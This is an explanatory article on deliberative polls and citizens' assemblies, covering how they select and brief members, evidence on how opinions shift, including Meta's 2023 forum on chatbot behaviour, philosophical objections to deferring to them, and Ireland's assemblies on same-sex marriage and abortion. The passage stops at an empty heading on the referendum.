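# Deliberative polling and citizens' assemblies as models for public input on AI

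## How deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies work

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies consult the public through a small group of people, selected at random to mirror a larger population, who learn about a public question and discuss it before giving an opinion. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. In a deliberative poll, the members answer the same confidential survey before and after the discussion and are not asked to agree. In a citizens' assembly, they meet over several sessions and vote on joint recommendations. According to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit research institute, organisers have held more than 600 assemblies, on subjects from town planning to abortion. Meta and other AI companies have since used both formats to ask how their products should behave.

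James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988 and developed the idea into a book in 1991. According to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, he drew on the polling pioneer George Gallup and on ancient Athens, where citizens picked by lot made many public decisions. Fishkin first directed a Center for Deliberative Polling at the University of Texas at Austin. According to the *Deliberative Polling Synopsis*, published by the Center for Deliberative Democracy, the center moved to Stanford and took that name on 1 September 2003. It is now the Deliberative Democracy Lab.

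### What polls and open meetings miss

Gallup hoped that polling would recreate the New England town meeting on a national scale, with newspapers and radio carrying the debate to the public and polls reporting the public's verdict. In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin explains why this did not happen. One opinion among millions changes almost nothing, so few people spend time on a complicated policy. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. Many respondents also dislike admitting that they have no view, so they give whatever answer comes to mind. When George Bishop, a researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked survey respondents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", people gave opinions on it. People who do talk about politics talk mostly to others who already agree with them.

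In 1996 some electricity companies in Texas had to consult local residents about their plans. Fishkin recounts that the companies doubted an ordinary poll would help, because their customers knew too little to have stable views. A town meeting open to everyone posed a different problem, since lobbyists and organised interests would have filled the room.

Fishkin sees a conflict of principles behind these practical troubles. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) define political equality as the equal counting of everyone's preferences, which a lottery can satisfy by giving each person the same chance of a say. They define deliberation as weighing competing considerations in a discussion that is informed, balanced and civil, treats arguments on their merits, and covers every view held by a significant part of the population. Fishkin adds mass participation as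 a third principle and argues that familiar institutions that secure any two of the three fall short on the other. A referendum counts votes equally and involves millions of people, but few of them have studied the question. Open meetings can combine participation with serious discussion, but the people who attend don't represent those who stay at home. A mini-public combines equality with deliberation but leaves nearly everyone out. Fishkin calls this a trilemma, but it is a claim about incentives, not a proof, and he allows that a whole public may occasionally deliberate, as in a constitutional crisis.

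A conventional poll measures what the public thinks. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell write in *Considered Opinions* that a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had more information and thought harder. This considered opinion is the view a person holds after hearing balanced information and opposing arguments. Fishkin accepts leaving most people out in order to make a claim about it, which no ordinary poll can do. To support this hypothetical claim, the participants must resemble the public before they start, and the briefing, experts and moderators must not push them in one direction.

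### The steps of a deliberative poll

The organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite the respondents to an event, usually held over a weekend, with travel, lodging and a payment provided. Because the survey comes first, the organisers can check whether the people who attend differ from those who decline in their opinions as well as in age or education. A national poll typically brings together 300 to 500 people.

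Those who accept receive a briefing document that gives the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. An advisory board of people with opposing stakes in the issue usually checks the document. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the board included the committees campaigning on both sides, and the document went through 19 drafts.

At the event, the organisers randomly assign participants to groups of about 15, where they talk with people they would seldom meet. A trained moderator draws out the quiet members, restrains the talkative ones and makes sure the group discusses each major argument in the briefing. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of opposing experts and politicians in a plenary session, but does not write a joint statement. Small-group and plenary sessions alternate, and at the end each participant fills in the original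 questionnaire again. Some organisers also survey a control group, who answer both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the discussion, to find out whether events in the news would have changed opinion anyway.

Participants who expect to question politicians on television start reading and arguing before the weekend begins. Fishkin tells of a woman who thanked him at the first poll because her husband, who had not opened a newspaper in 30 years of marriage, had started reading every newspaper every day. Reading at home can be one-sided, however. Before a Danish poll on adopting the euro, an extra questionnaire between the first interview and the weekend showed that supporters had learned the facts that favoured joining and opponents the facts that favoured staying out. By the end of the weekend, each side had also learned the other's facts. This is some evidence that the balanced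 sessions add something to private study, although a before-and-after survey alone cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the discussion and the experts.

### Manchester, April 1994

The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester on the weekend of 15 April 1994, almost six years after Fishkin's article. Its subject was crime and what to do about it. Interviewers questioned 869 registered voters from 40 parliamentary constituencies, a response rate of 74 per cent, and offered them £50 to attend the weekend. About a third of those interviewed came (301 people), or roughly a quarter of those originally approached, so the participants had selected themselves to a considerable degree. Luskin and colleagues compared them with the interviewees who stayed away on 102 items and found statistically significant differences on 14, where chance alone would produce about five. Most of the differences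 were small. The clearest was in knowledge, with participants 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer on five of eight factual questions.

They spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties. Afterward, their average answers on 35 of 52 policy items differed significantly from those in the first survey. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. Support for a suspect's right to remain silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19, and support for only warning a child caught burgling for the first time rose from 3.24 to 3.60. The participants had not become more lenient on crime in general, since approval of the death penalty for some crimes was 3.80 before and 3.79 after.

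The average answer on the death penalty did not change, but only 58 per cent of participants gave exactly the same answer both times. The others' changes cancelled out, so an average shift understates how many people changed their minds.

Participants' opinions could have shifted because they learned about the issue or because they drifted towards the views of their group. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life than the rest of the European Community together rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Participants who answered most factual questions correctly at the end had also moved furthest in the general direction of change on four of five policy indices. Luskin and colleagues take this as a sign that information drove the shifts. A high final score may reflect what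 a person knew on arrival, but they preferred it to the gain in score because people who start near the top of a seven-question test have little room to gain. To check for group pressure, they compared opinions before and after in 20 groups on five indices, giving 100 cases. The group's average moved away from the middle of the scale in 46 cases, and opinions within the group drew closer together in 53. Consistent pressure to radicalise or conform would have produced much higher figures.

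The poll had no control group, so a change in the news between the first interview and the weekend could explain part of the shift in opinion. It is less likely to explain why so many people learned the size of the prison population.

### How a citizens' assembly chooses its members

A public authority usually commissions a citizens' assembly and sets its question. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a practical guide, advises the authority to publicly promise to respond to the recommendations and to have an independent organisation run the event. That organisation sends invitations to randomly selected people, often 10,000 to 30,000 of them, and a second lottery picks the assembly from those willing to take part. This kind of selection is called sortition. Local assemblies usually have 25 to 40 members, while national ones in Ireland and France have had between 100 and 185.

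The second lottery cannot be a simple random draw, because volunteers are not typical of the population. College graduates, for example, accept invitations more readily than others, according to Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes the typical pool as highly self-selected in ideology too. Organisers therefore set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group. A panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

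A hypothetical example shows what quotas can and cannot do. Suppose that 30 per cent of a population are graduates, and that 50 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of non-graduates are very worried about climate change, or 43 per cent overall. Graduates volunteer more readily than non-graduates, and worried people more readily than unworried ones. The pool of 1,000 volunteers therefore contains 600 graduates, of whom 80 per cent are very worried, and 400 non-graduates, of whom 60 per cent are. The organisers want to select 100 members and set a quota for education alone.

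| | Population | Volunteer pool | Expected among 100 members, no quota | Expected among 100 members, education quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 30% | 60% | 60 | 30 |
| Very worried about climate change | 43% | 72% | 72 | 66 |

The quota makes the assembly's education mix match the public's. It also lowers the number of worried members from 72 to 66, because graduates in the pool are more likely to be worried and the quota reduces their number. But the share of worried members is still 23 points higher than in the public, because worried people volunteered at a higher rate within both education groups, which a quota on education can't correct.

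In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) drew simulated panels from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents. Panels drawn with demographic quotas, even with party affiliation added, matched the pool's spread of climate concern no better than panels drawn at random. A quota on climate concern itself reduced the error substantially. The test measured only how well panels matched the pool, and people who volunteer for real assemblies may differ more from the public than survey respondents do. The researchers also asked people which of two imaginary members would represent them better, and political alignment counted for more than any demographic trait. Organisers mostly balance assemblies on gender, age, place and social position, so they may leave unbalanced the traits that the public cares about most. But they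 cannot balance every trait, because each added quota makes it harder to find a panel that satisfies them all.

Quotas also make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. In the example above, 400 non-graduates compete for 70 places and 600 graduates for 30, so a non-graduate volunteer has a 17.5 per cent chance of selection and a graduate 5 per cent. Some of this inequality is unavoidable, but Flanigan and colleagues found that much of it could be avoided. In one real assembly of 110 people drawn from 1,727 volunteers, an equal chance would have been 6.4 per cent, yet a widely used algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less. Their replacement first makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas permit, then the second lowest, and so on. It raised the minimum in that assembly to 2.6 per cent. Algorithms that equalise chances can still limit the lottery to a few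 possible panels, so that one volunteer's selection depends on another's. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) presents a method that keeps the draw as close to uniform as the quotas and prescribed chances allow.

The balance can also slip after selection, because months may pass before the first session and some members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, members of racial minorities, indigenous people and people with the least education or insecure housing dropped out more often than others. Organisers keep reserves for this reason. Some select a duplicate panel and pay it to attend the first day, while others start with extra members from groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies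 to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then pick the reserves most likely to restore the quotas. On real data, their method kept panels closer to the quotas than the usual rules of thumb did, with fewer reserves.

### From discussion to recommendations

Members first learn about the issue. DemocracyNext recommends giving them an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and equal time with speakers from across the range of opinion, and says they should be able to call their own experts. Members then discuss the issue in small groups and plenary sessions led by facilitators, draft recommendations, and vote on the final set. Its guide sets a minimum of four full days, or about 40 hours. National assemblies have often lasted 15 to 25 days, while the participants in Manchester had about ten and a half hours.

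Citizens' assemblies spend most of their extra time on the joint text, which is what the commissioning authority gains. Participants in a deliberative poll can only answer the organisers' questions, while assembly members can reject the choices offered, attach conditions, combine two proposals into a third, and give reasons in their own words. A minister who receives a poll average of 3.19 on a five-point scale still has to work out what policy would fit that result.

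The need to agree changes what an assembly's result measures. Fishkin considers it a strength of deliberative polls that participants can give their sincere views at the end without social pressure for consensus. An assembly member may accept a recommendation to avoid wasting weeks of shared work, or because the alternative is no recommendation, and that vote counts the same as an enthusiast's. Assemblies are also smaller, which makes their results less precise as estimates of public opinion. If 301 people were a simple random sample, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points; with 40 people it would be about 15. An assembly's vote is therefore a poor estimate of how the whole population would divide, even before allowing for self-selection. It is better evidence that a varied group, given time, could find a proposal that most of its members would support.

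### Should anyone else defer to them?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts much of what advocates say about mini-publics but denies that it entitles these groups to power. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) criticizes proposals to let mini-publics make binding decisions without ratification by voters. Such proposals claim both that deliberation works as a filter that improves raw opinion and that random selection makes the group a mirror of the people. In her view, these claims undermine each other. The sample mirrors the public at the start, but deliberation is meant to change the participants' minds, and once it does, they no longer think as the public does. She would call it "usurpation" to then present their conclusions as the people's voice.

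Lafont argues that if the group deserves power only because the filter improves its judgments, there is no reason to insist on a cross-section of citizens. Experts might judge better still, as might a panel that excluded biased members the way courts exclude biased jurors. The same reasoning would also count against letting uninformed voters choose a government.

Disagreement within the group is a problem for the other fallback, the mirror argument that citizens should trust the group because its members are like them. The minority heard the same evidence for the same number of hours and reached the opposite conclusion, so an absent citizen cannot assume they would have joined the majority. Lafont points out that someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty relief cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. If citizens read the arguments before deciding which side to trust,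 they are relying on their own judgment, and the mini-public has not settled the question for them.

Fishkin replies that governments must decide collectively, whatever each individual would have concluded, and that the real choice is between the majority view before deliberation and the majority view after it. His example is a deliberative poll on pensions held in Japan in 2011. Support for a system of privately invested pension funds fell from 69 per cent before the discussion to 29 per cent afterwards, mainly because participants had come to understand the risk they would bear. Both figures come from a sample that leaves out almost everyone, and Fishkin asks why a government should prefer the one that reflects less thought. Nobody would convict a defendant on a vote that the jury took before the trial. He adds that deference need not be blind if the reasons for the change are published.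 Other defenders argue that people constantly rely on others' judgment and remain independent as long as they decide for themselves when and how far to do so.

These replies make a good case for listening to a mini-public but a weaker one for the proposal Lafont attacks, because a better-informed majority of strangers is still not answerable to the people it would bind. Fishkin partly concedes this by pointing out that most mini-publics only advise, and that elected authorities decide whether to adopt their proposals. Lafont's worry remains even then. She discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal to give criminal sentencing to a commission that would include ordinary citizens and be out of reach of politicians who exploit public anger after a terrible crime. The Manchester results suggest that such citizens might well become less punitive. But the rest of the country would not have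 changed its mind, and Lafont expects it to be as receptive as before to the next campaign for harsher sentences. She argues that only a public that has itself been persuaded is safe from such campaigns.

Fishkin's most ambitious answer is to extend the discussion to everyone. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to meet in their communities and discuss public questions in the format of a deliberative poll. Fishkin has since worked with Stanford engineers on an automated moderator that could run very large numbers of small online groups at lower cost. Few people would have to defer to a discussion they had missed if nearly everyone took part. But Fishkin acknowledges that if only volunteers took part, the organisers would lose the representative sample they need to say what the whole public would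 think.

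## Surveys with control groups: who takes part and how opinions change

Unlike the Manchester poll, some later polls had a control group. A well-documented example is the deliberative poll that Meta held in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Meta, which calls its public consultations Community Forums, ran the poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online over a weekend, in a separate event for each country. They rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) before and after deliberating.

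### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the forum. They came from opt-in panels, lists of people who have signed up to answer surveys. A third of them, 5,476 people, said they would be interested in an online discussion. Of these, 3,974 received an invitation and the other 1,502 became potential controls, who would only answer the surveys.

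| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to take part | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Final participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Final controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

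The final participants were 39 per cent of those invited and about 9 per cent of those interviewed. They had joined a survey panel, expressed interest and given up part of a weekend, and some kinds of people were probably more willing than others at each step. YouGov corrected for this by weighting the results, mainly on age, gender and education. Weighting counts members of underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to the general population of each country. But about 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. If the forum attracted too many AI enthusiasts, weighting by age and education would not correct for that, and quotas in a citizens' assembly have the same limit.

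A larger sample would not correct the bias that arises if people who volunteer think differently from those who don't. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, point out that a sample of 400 is almost as precise for a country of 300 million as for a city of 300,000, and that a few hundred people are usually enough to detect important changes. But this reasoning applies only to the chance error in a random draw.

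Researchers check attitudinal representativeness, meaning how closely participants' opinions before the discussion match those of the population they represent. Fishkin and Luskin recommend comparing participants with the interviewees who did not attend, as the Manchester researchers had done. Chang and colleagues instead compared participants with the control group, whose members had also expressed interest. This comparison cannot show how participants differed from the 10,868 interviewees who had not. If enthusiasts were twice as likely to volunteer, both groups would overrepresent them equally and would still look matched.

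The comparison does help answer the narrower question of whether the controls are a fair baseline for the participants. With 36 proposals, chance alone would produce about two significant differences per country. There was one in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil, but 13 in Germany. The widest German gap was on letting users who know they are talking to a chatbot use it however they like, including for romance. Participants rated this proposal 3.77 on average and controls 4.83. Chang and colleagues consider the German differences small because the two groups leaned the same way on each proposal.

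Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Polarization*, a later analysis of the same data, that the organisers assigned people to the two groups at random. Random assignment should make the groups alike, but 61 per cent of the invited people dropped out, compared with 26 per cent of the controls. Attending a weekend of discussions takes more commitment than filling in a second questionnaire, so those who remained in the two groups may have differed from each other.

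### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

To estimate the forum's effect, Chang and colleagues used a calculation called difference in differences, which subtracts the controls' average change from the participants' average change:

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal would let chatbots use a person's past conversations to improve the service even without informing that person. American participants' average rating of it fell by 0.96 points, from 5.11 before the forum to 4.15 afterwards. The control group's rating also fell, by 0.37 points, from 5.14 to 4.77. The difference between the two declines, about 0.6 points, is the estimated effect of the forum. Surveying only the participants would have put the effect at 0.96.

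The subtraction assumes that participants would have changed by as much as the controls did if they had not taken part. That is plausible here because the two groups started almost level. It is harder to accept for the largest German result, on whether chatbots should draw mainly on organisations from the user's own country. The participants' average rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the controls' fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The difference in differences is 1.01 points, but more than half of it comes from the fall among the controls. Five of Germany's eight significant results concern proposals on which the groups already disagreed, and in all five the shift was in the direction that would close the initial gap. Gaps that arise partly by chance tend to shrink when people answer again, so some of this apparent effect may be a statistical artefact.

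Using controls greatly reduces the number of changes that researchers can attribute to the discussion. American participants' average ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals, but only four of these changes differed significantly from the controls'. On some proposals, the controls' ratings had moved in the same direction. Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' also adds the control group's sampling error, which makes small effects harder to detect.

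Across the four countries, Chang and colleagues found significant differences in differences in 30 of 144 tests: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, 11 in Spain and four in the United States. If discussion had no effect, about seven tests would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Ten of the 30 also passed the 1 per cent threshold, where chance would produce one or two. The tests are not independent, because the same people rated many similar proposals, but chance is a poor explanation for the whole set. It is still a reasonable explanation for some of the individual results, though the count alone does not show which.

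Agreement between countries is better evidence, since each had its own sample and discussions. In all four, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell further among participants than among controls, and the difference was significant in every country except Germany. Most of the other tests found no clear effect. Chang and colleagues argue that these results matter too, because an opinion that a participant keeps after hearing the case against it is also a considered one.

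### Do small groups distort opinion?

Country averages can hide what happens in the small groups. People seek approval and avoid disagreement, so members of a group might converge on one opinion or adopt a more extreme version of the view they started with. Those with more education or status might also pull the others towards their own position. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls, 16 of them in Britain or the United States. The polls involved 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The researchers counted each issue a group discussed as a separate case, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

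They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and defined three measures:

- Homogenization is the fall in the spread of opinion within a group. H = s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after discussion.
- Polarization is the movement of a group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. P = (m₂ − m₁) × S, where m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after, and S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below.
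- Domination is the movement of a group's average towards the initial view of its advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better paid. D = (m₂ − m₁) × R, where R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it.

Homogenization, polarization and domination were all close to zero on average. Homogenization was 0.013. Polarization was −0.022, so the typical group moved very slightly towards the middle. For comparison, polarization would be −0.025 if five members of a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Domination was between −0.015 and 0.008, depending on the type of advantage. Opinions within the group drew closer together in about 60 per cent of cases, and the group's average became more extreme in about 45 per cent.

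Individual participants may have changed their opinions more than these low figures suggest. In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin distinguish gross change, how far individuals move in either direction, from net change, what remains after opposite movements cancel out. They regard net change as more important for democracy, because there is no reason to change policy if overall opinion stays the same. In the 21 polls, the average net change was 0.092 and the average gross change 0.203, equivalent to about 0.9 and 2 points on the scale in Meta's forum. These averages are not adjusted for change in a control group.

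Luskin and colleagues reason that social pressure would push all three measures well above zero, whereas people who weigh arguments on their merits could move in any direction. They infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits. The figures are good evidence against strong, routine conformity within groups, but much weaker evidence that good reasons changed people's minds, because other influences could also leave the averages near zero. Suppose a slanted briefing shifts every group 0.1 towards the upper end of the scale. A group that started at 0.6 then has a polarization score of 0.1, and one that started at 0.4 has a score of −0.1. These scores average zero even though the briefing moved both groups in the same direction.

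Fishkin is one of the authors, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful. The data are public, so others can at least check the calculations. The authors expect more homogenization where members have to reach a joint decision, as in a citizens' assembly, or vote by show of hands, and they do not claim that their result holds for every kind of mini-public.

### Who changes places with whom

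Averages and spreads can also miss large changes of mind. For example, three people might rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion. If their ratings become 4, 5 and 6, the first and third people have moved towards the middle without changing sides. If the ratings instead become 6, 5 and 4, those two people have switched sides, but the average and spread are the same as in the first case.

Goyal and colleagues measure this reordering with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the same person gives the higher rating in both surveys:

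τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The value is 1 in the first case above and −1 in the second. Goyal and colleagues calculated it for Meta's 2023 forum and for a larger one in 2022, which had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The median was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls in 2022, and 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls in 2023. Participants changed places more than controls did on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023.

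The control groups' values are also far below 1, which means that people's positions relative to one another shifted a great deal between two surveys even without any briefing or discussion. Some of this shift must come from inconsistent answering, and some of the gross change in the 21 polls probably does too.

The controls' opinions also converged. Their spread narrowed on 97 per cent of questions in 2022 and 98 per cent in 2023, with a typical fall in variance of 6 or 7 per cent. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to panel conditioning, in which answering a survey once affects how people answer it the next time. The questions may prompt people to think the issue over on their own. Without controls, researchers could easily mistake this convergence for an effect of discussion. The slight homogenization in the 21 polls may be an example. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.245, a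 6 per cent fall in variance gives a homogenization score of about 0.007, more than half of the average that Luskin and colleagues found.

The pattern was less uniform among participants. Discussion sometimes increased their disagreement, which grew on 39 per cent of questions in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. Discussion also helped people form opinions. In 2023 the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent among participants, but only from 8.3 to 8.2 per cent among controls.

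Goyal and colleagues see the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of moving together. However, they calculated it across all participants, not within each discussion room. If everyone in one room followed its most forceful speaker up two points, and everyone in another followed theirs down two, the order within each room would stay the same, but many pairs of people from different rooms would switch order. Conformity within rooms could therefore account for some of the reordering.

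### What moves people

Some researchers now treat deliberative polls as a model of good influence, which makes it more important to know why participants' opinions change. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for how language models affect users' views, presents the polls as a way of changing opinions without manipulation, and cites studies in which participants both gained knowledge and changed their minds. The polls can serve as this standard only if learning and argument caused the changes.

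Goyal and colleagues matched transcripts from 116 rooms with participants' later survey answers in a 2021 deliberative poll with 38 American colleges and universities. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements for support, justification and novelty. In rooms where speakers favoured a proposal more strongly, opinion moved further towards it. A one-point increase in average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a shift of 1.6 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views better, while new ideas made no detectable difference. Opinion also shifted, by 1.2 points, among people who had said nothing on the topic, so speakers announcing a change of mind cannot fully explain the pattern.

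This evidence is observational, and the poll had no control group. The briefing might have persuaded most participants in a room before anyone spoke, which would produce both supportive statements and a shift in survey answers. The model's "justification" rating measured only whether a statement included examples or anecdotes supporting the speaker's point, so a vivid but misleading story could score well.

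A deliberative poll held in Brussels in May 2009 brought together 348 people from across the European Union to discuss immigration and climate change. A control group of 729 people answered the first and last surveys. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, reports that the participants' average on a ten-point index of support for immigration rose from 5.47 in April to 5.79 in August, while the controls' average went from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants also came to feel more European and to judge the EU more favourably, although neither was a topic of discussion.

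Sanders tested five explanations, including self-selection, since participants were better educated and more interested in politics than the controls. When Sanders reweighted the participants to resemble the controls on education, gender and political interest, the estimated effect on immigration attitudes rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41 of a point. This does not rule out self-selection, because people who agree to spend a weekend debating may be more open to changing their minds.

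The other four explanations were gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform to the group, and the influence of the documents, experts, politicians and fellow participants. Sanders tested whether each one predicted which participants changed their opinions most. Sanders counted 72 estimates, of which three or four would be expected to be significant by chance. Four were significant, and one of those was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Sanders found no consistent effect from either the gain in knowledge or the final knowledge score, which conflicts with the Manchester study, where the best-informed participants had changed their opinions most.

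With only 348 participants, the study could have missed modest effects. Sanders also had to rely on participants' own ratings of the discussions and speakers, which are cruder than transcripts. If one person changed their mind because of an expert and another because of a neighbour at lunch, no single explanation would stand out. The failure to find a mechanism therefore doesn't show that argument had no influence, but this poll doesn't support the claim that argument caused the change.

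Sanders suggests another possible explanation, that the liberal-minded academics who generally organise deliberative polls may influence the whole event with their outlook, even when they try to be neutral. This would fit the warmer feelings towards the EU. Tests for conformity within small groups would miss this influence because it would reach every group. A control group would not expose it either, because the controls experience neither the event's atmosphere nor its arguments, so difference in differences measures the combined effect of both. To separate them, Sanders proposes an experiment in which organisers run otherwise identical polls but vary the tone and outlook with which they present them.

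## Cases in which deliberation was tied to a public decision

A deliberative poll with a control group can show how participants' opinions changed, but not whether anyone in power paid attention to the results. Case studies can show who received a mini-public's recommendations, what politicians changed or dropped, and who took the final vote. But they cannot show what would have happened without the deliberation, because a government that sets up an assembly may already want the reform, and the public may already agree with it.

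### Ireland's Constitutional Convention

Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so a proposal to amend it needs the support of the government, the parliament (the Oireachtas) and the voters. The Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. The government promised to respond to each of its reports within four months.

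In April 2013, 79 per cent of the members of Ireland's Constitutional Convention voted to let same-sex couples marry. The government called a referendum, and on 22 May 2015 voters approved the change by 62 to 38 per cent. On the same day they voted by 73 to 27 per cent against another of the Convention's proposals, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21.

According to a note by the Citizens' Assembly (2017), the Convention's successor, Convention members filled in ballots at their tables, and two academics and two members counted them in full view of the room. Opinion polls had shown majority support for same-sex marriage before the Convention met. The two parties in the coalition government had disagreed about holding a referendum and sent the question to the Convention as a compromise. The Convention's vote made a referendum easier to call, though nobody can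 say whether one would have taken place anyway.

### The assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution by 67 to 33 per cent. It protected the "right to life of the unborn" with "due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In practice, abortion was legal only if the woman's life was at risk. In 2016 parliament gave the question to a new Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and no politicians, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy.

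The assembly's own account, *Selection of Members*, says the polling company RED C sent interviewers door to door in randomly chosen districts, with quotas for gender, age and social class. They excluded anyone who had campaigned on the assembly's topics or intended to, but not people who had only expressed a view. Campaign groups could make submissions instead. The rule kept organised advocates out, but it also excluded some of the citizens who cared most about abortion.

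RED C recruited 24 replacement members between the opening meeting in October 2016 and the February 2017 meeting, and 13 of them joined after the first working weekend. Laffoy then stopped replacing members who left, because newcomers would have had too much evidence to catch up on. About 90 members voted at the final weekend in April 2017.

A more serious fault emerged in February 2018, three months before the referendum. A Citizens' Assembly statement says that a random check revealed that one RED C recruiter had found seven new members by telephone, through friends and family. The seven had attended only one weekend, in January 2018, when the assembly discussed how the state should hold referendums. Laffoy ruled that the majority view on four of that weekend's questions could no longer be determined. On one of them, the winning option had received only 52 per cent, so their seven votes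 could have decided it.

The Pro Life Campaign said that the affair put a "question mark" over the abortion referendum, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report*. But the seven people joined long after the abortion votes, so they cannot have affected those votes. RED C concluded that this was an isolated incident, but it based that conclusion on an audit of its own work.

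### What the members heard and how they voted

The assembly considered abortion over five weekends, Laffoy told a parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2017). Members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides. Women also described how the abortion laws had affected them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legislate for abortion*.

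Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reports that the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" and accused it of abandoning "even the pretence of balance". The size of the majorities cannot settle this dispute, because either a slanted programme or a fair hearing of strong arguments could have produced them. Critics could at least inspect the programme, because the assembly broadcast its plenary sessions and published its documents.

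Members voted by secret ballot on a series of questions. The percentages below leave out abstentions.

| Question | Majority answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Should the Eighth Amendment stay in full? | No | 87% |
| Should voters repeal it, or replace or amend it? | Replace or amend it | 56% |
| Should the constitution set the rules on abortion, or should parliament? | Parliament | 57% |
| Should abortion be lawful without restriction as to reasons? | Yes | 64% |

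The second vote was 50 to 39, so six people changing sides would have reversed it. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that some members said they had voted against outright repeal because of Laffoy's legal advice. Laffoy refused to rerun the ballot. The third vote made the dispute less important because it gave parliament the power to legislate, much as repeal would have.

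Campaigners on both sides reported the fourth result in the way that suited them. Amnesty International (2017), which wanted reform, called it a two-thirds majority. The anti-abortion group SPUC, in *"Unrepresentative sham" of a Citizen's Assembly throws abortion referendum into dispute*, says that 48 per cent of members supported abortion on demand up to 12 weeks. That figure is a share of only the members who voted yes on the fourth question. Of the same group, 44 per cent preferred a limit of 22 weeks and 8 per cent wanted no limit. So only about 31 per cent of all those voting chose a 12-week limit, but 64 per cent wanted to allow abortion on request until at least 12 weeks.

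The assembly's report, published in June 2017, contained five additional recommendations. According to TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017), these came from members' personal opinions. The members had not voted on them, so they carry less weight than the ballot results.

### From the assembly to the referendum

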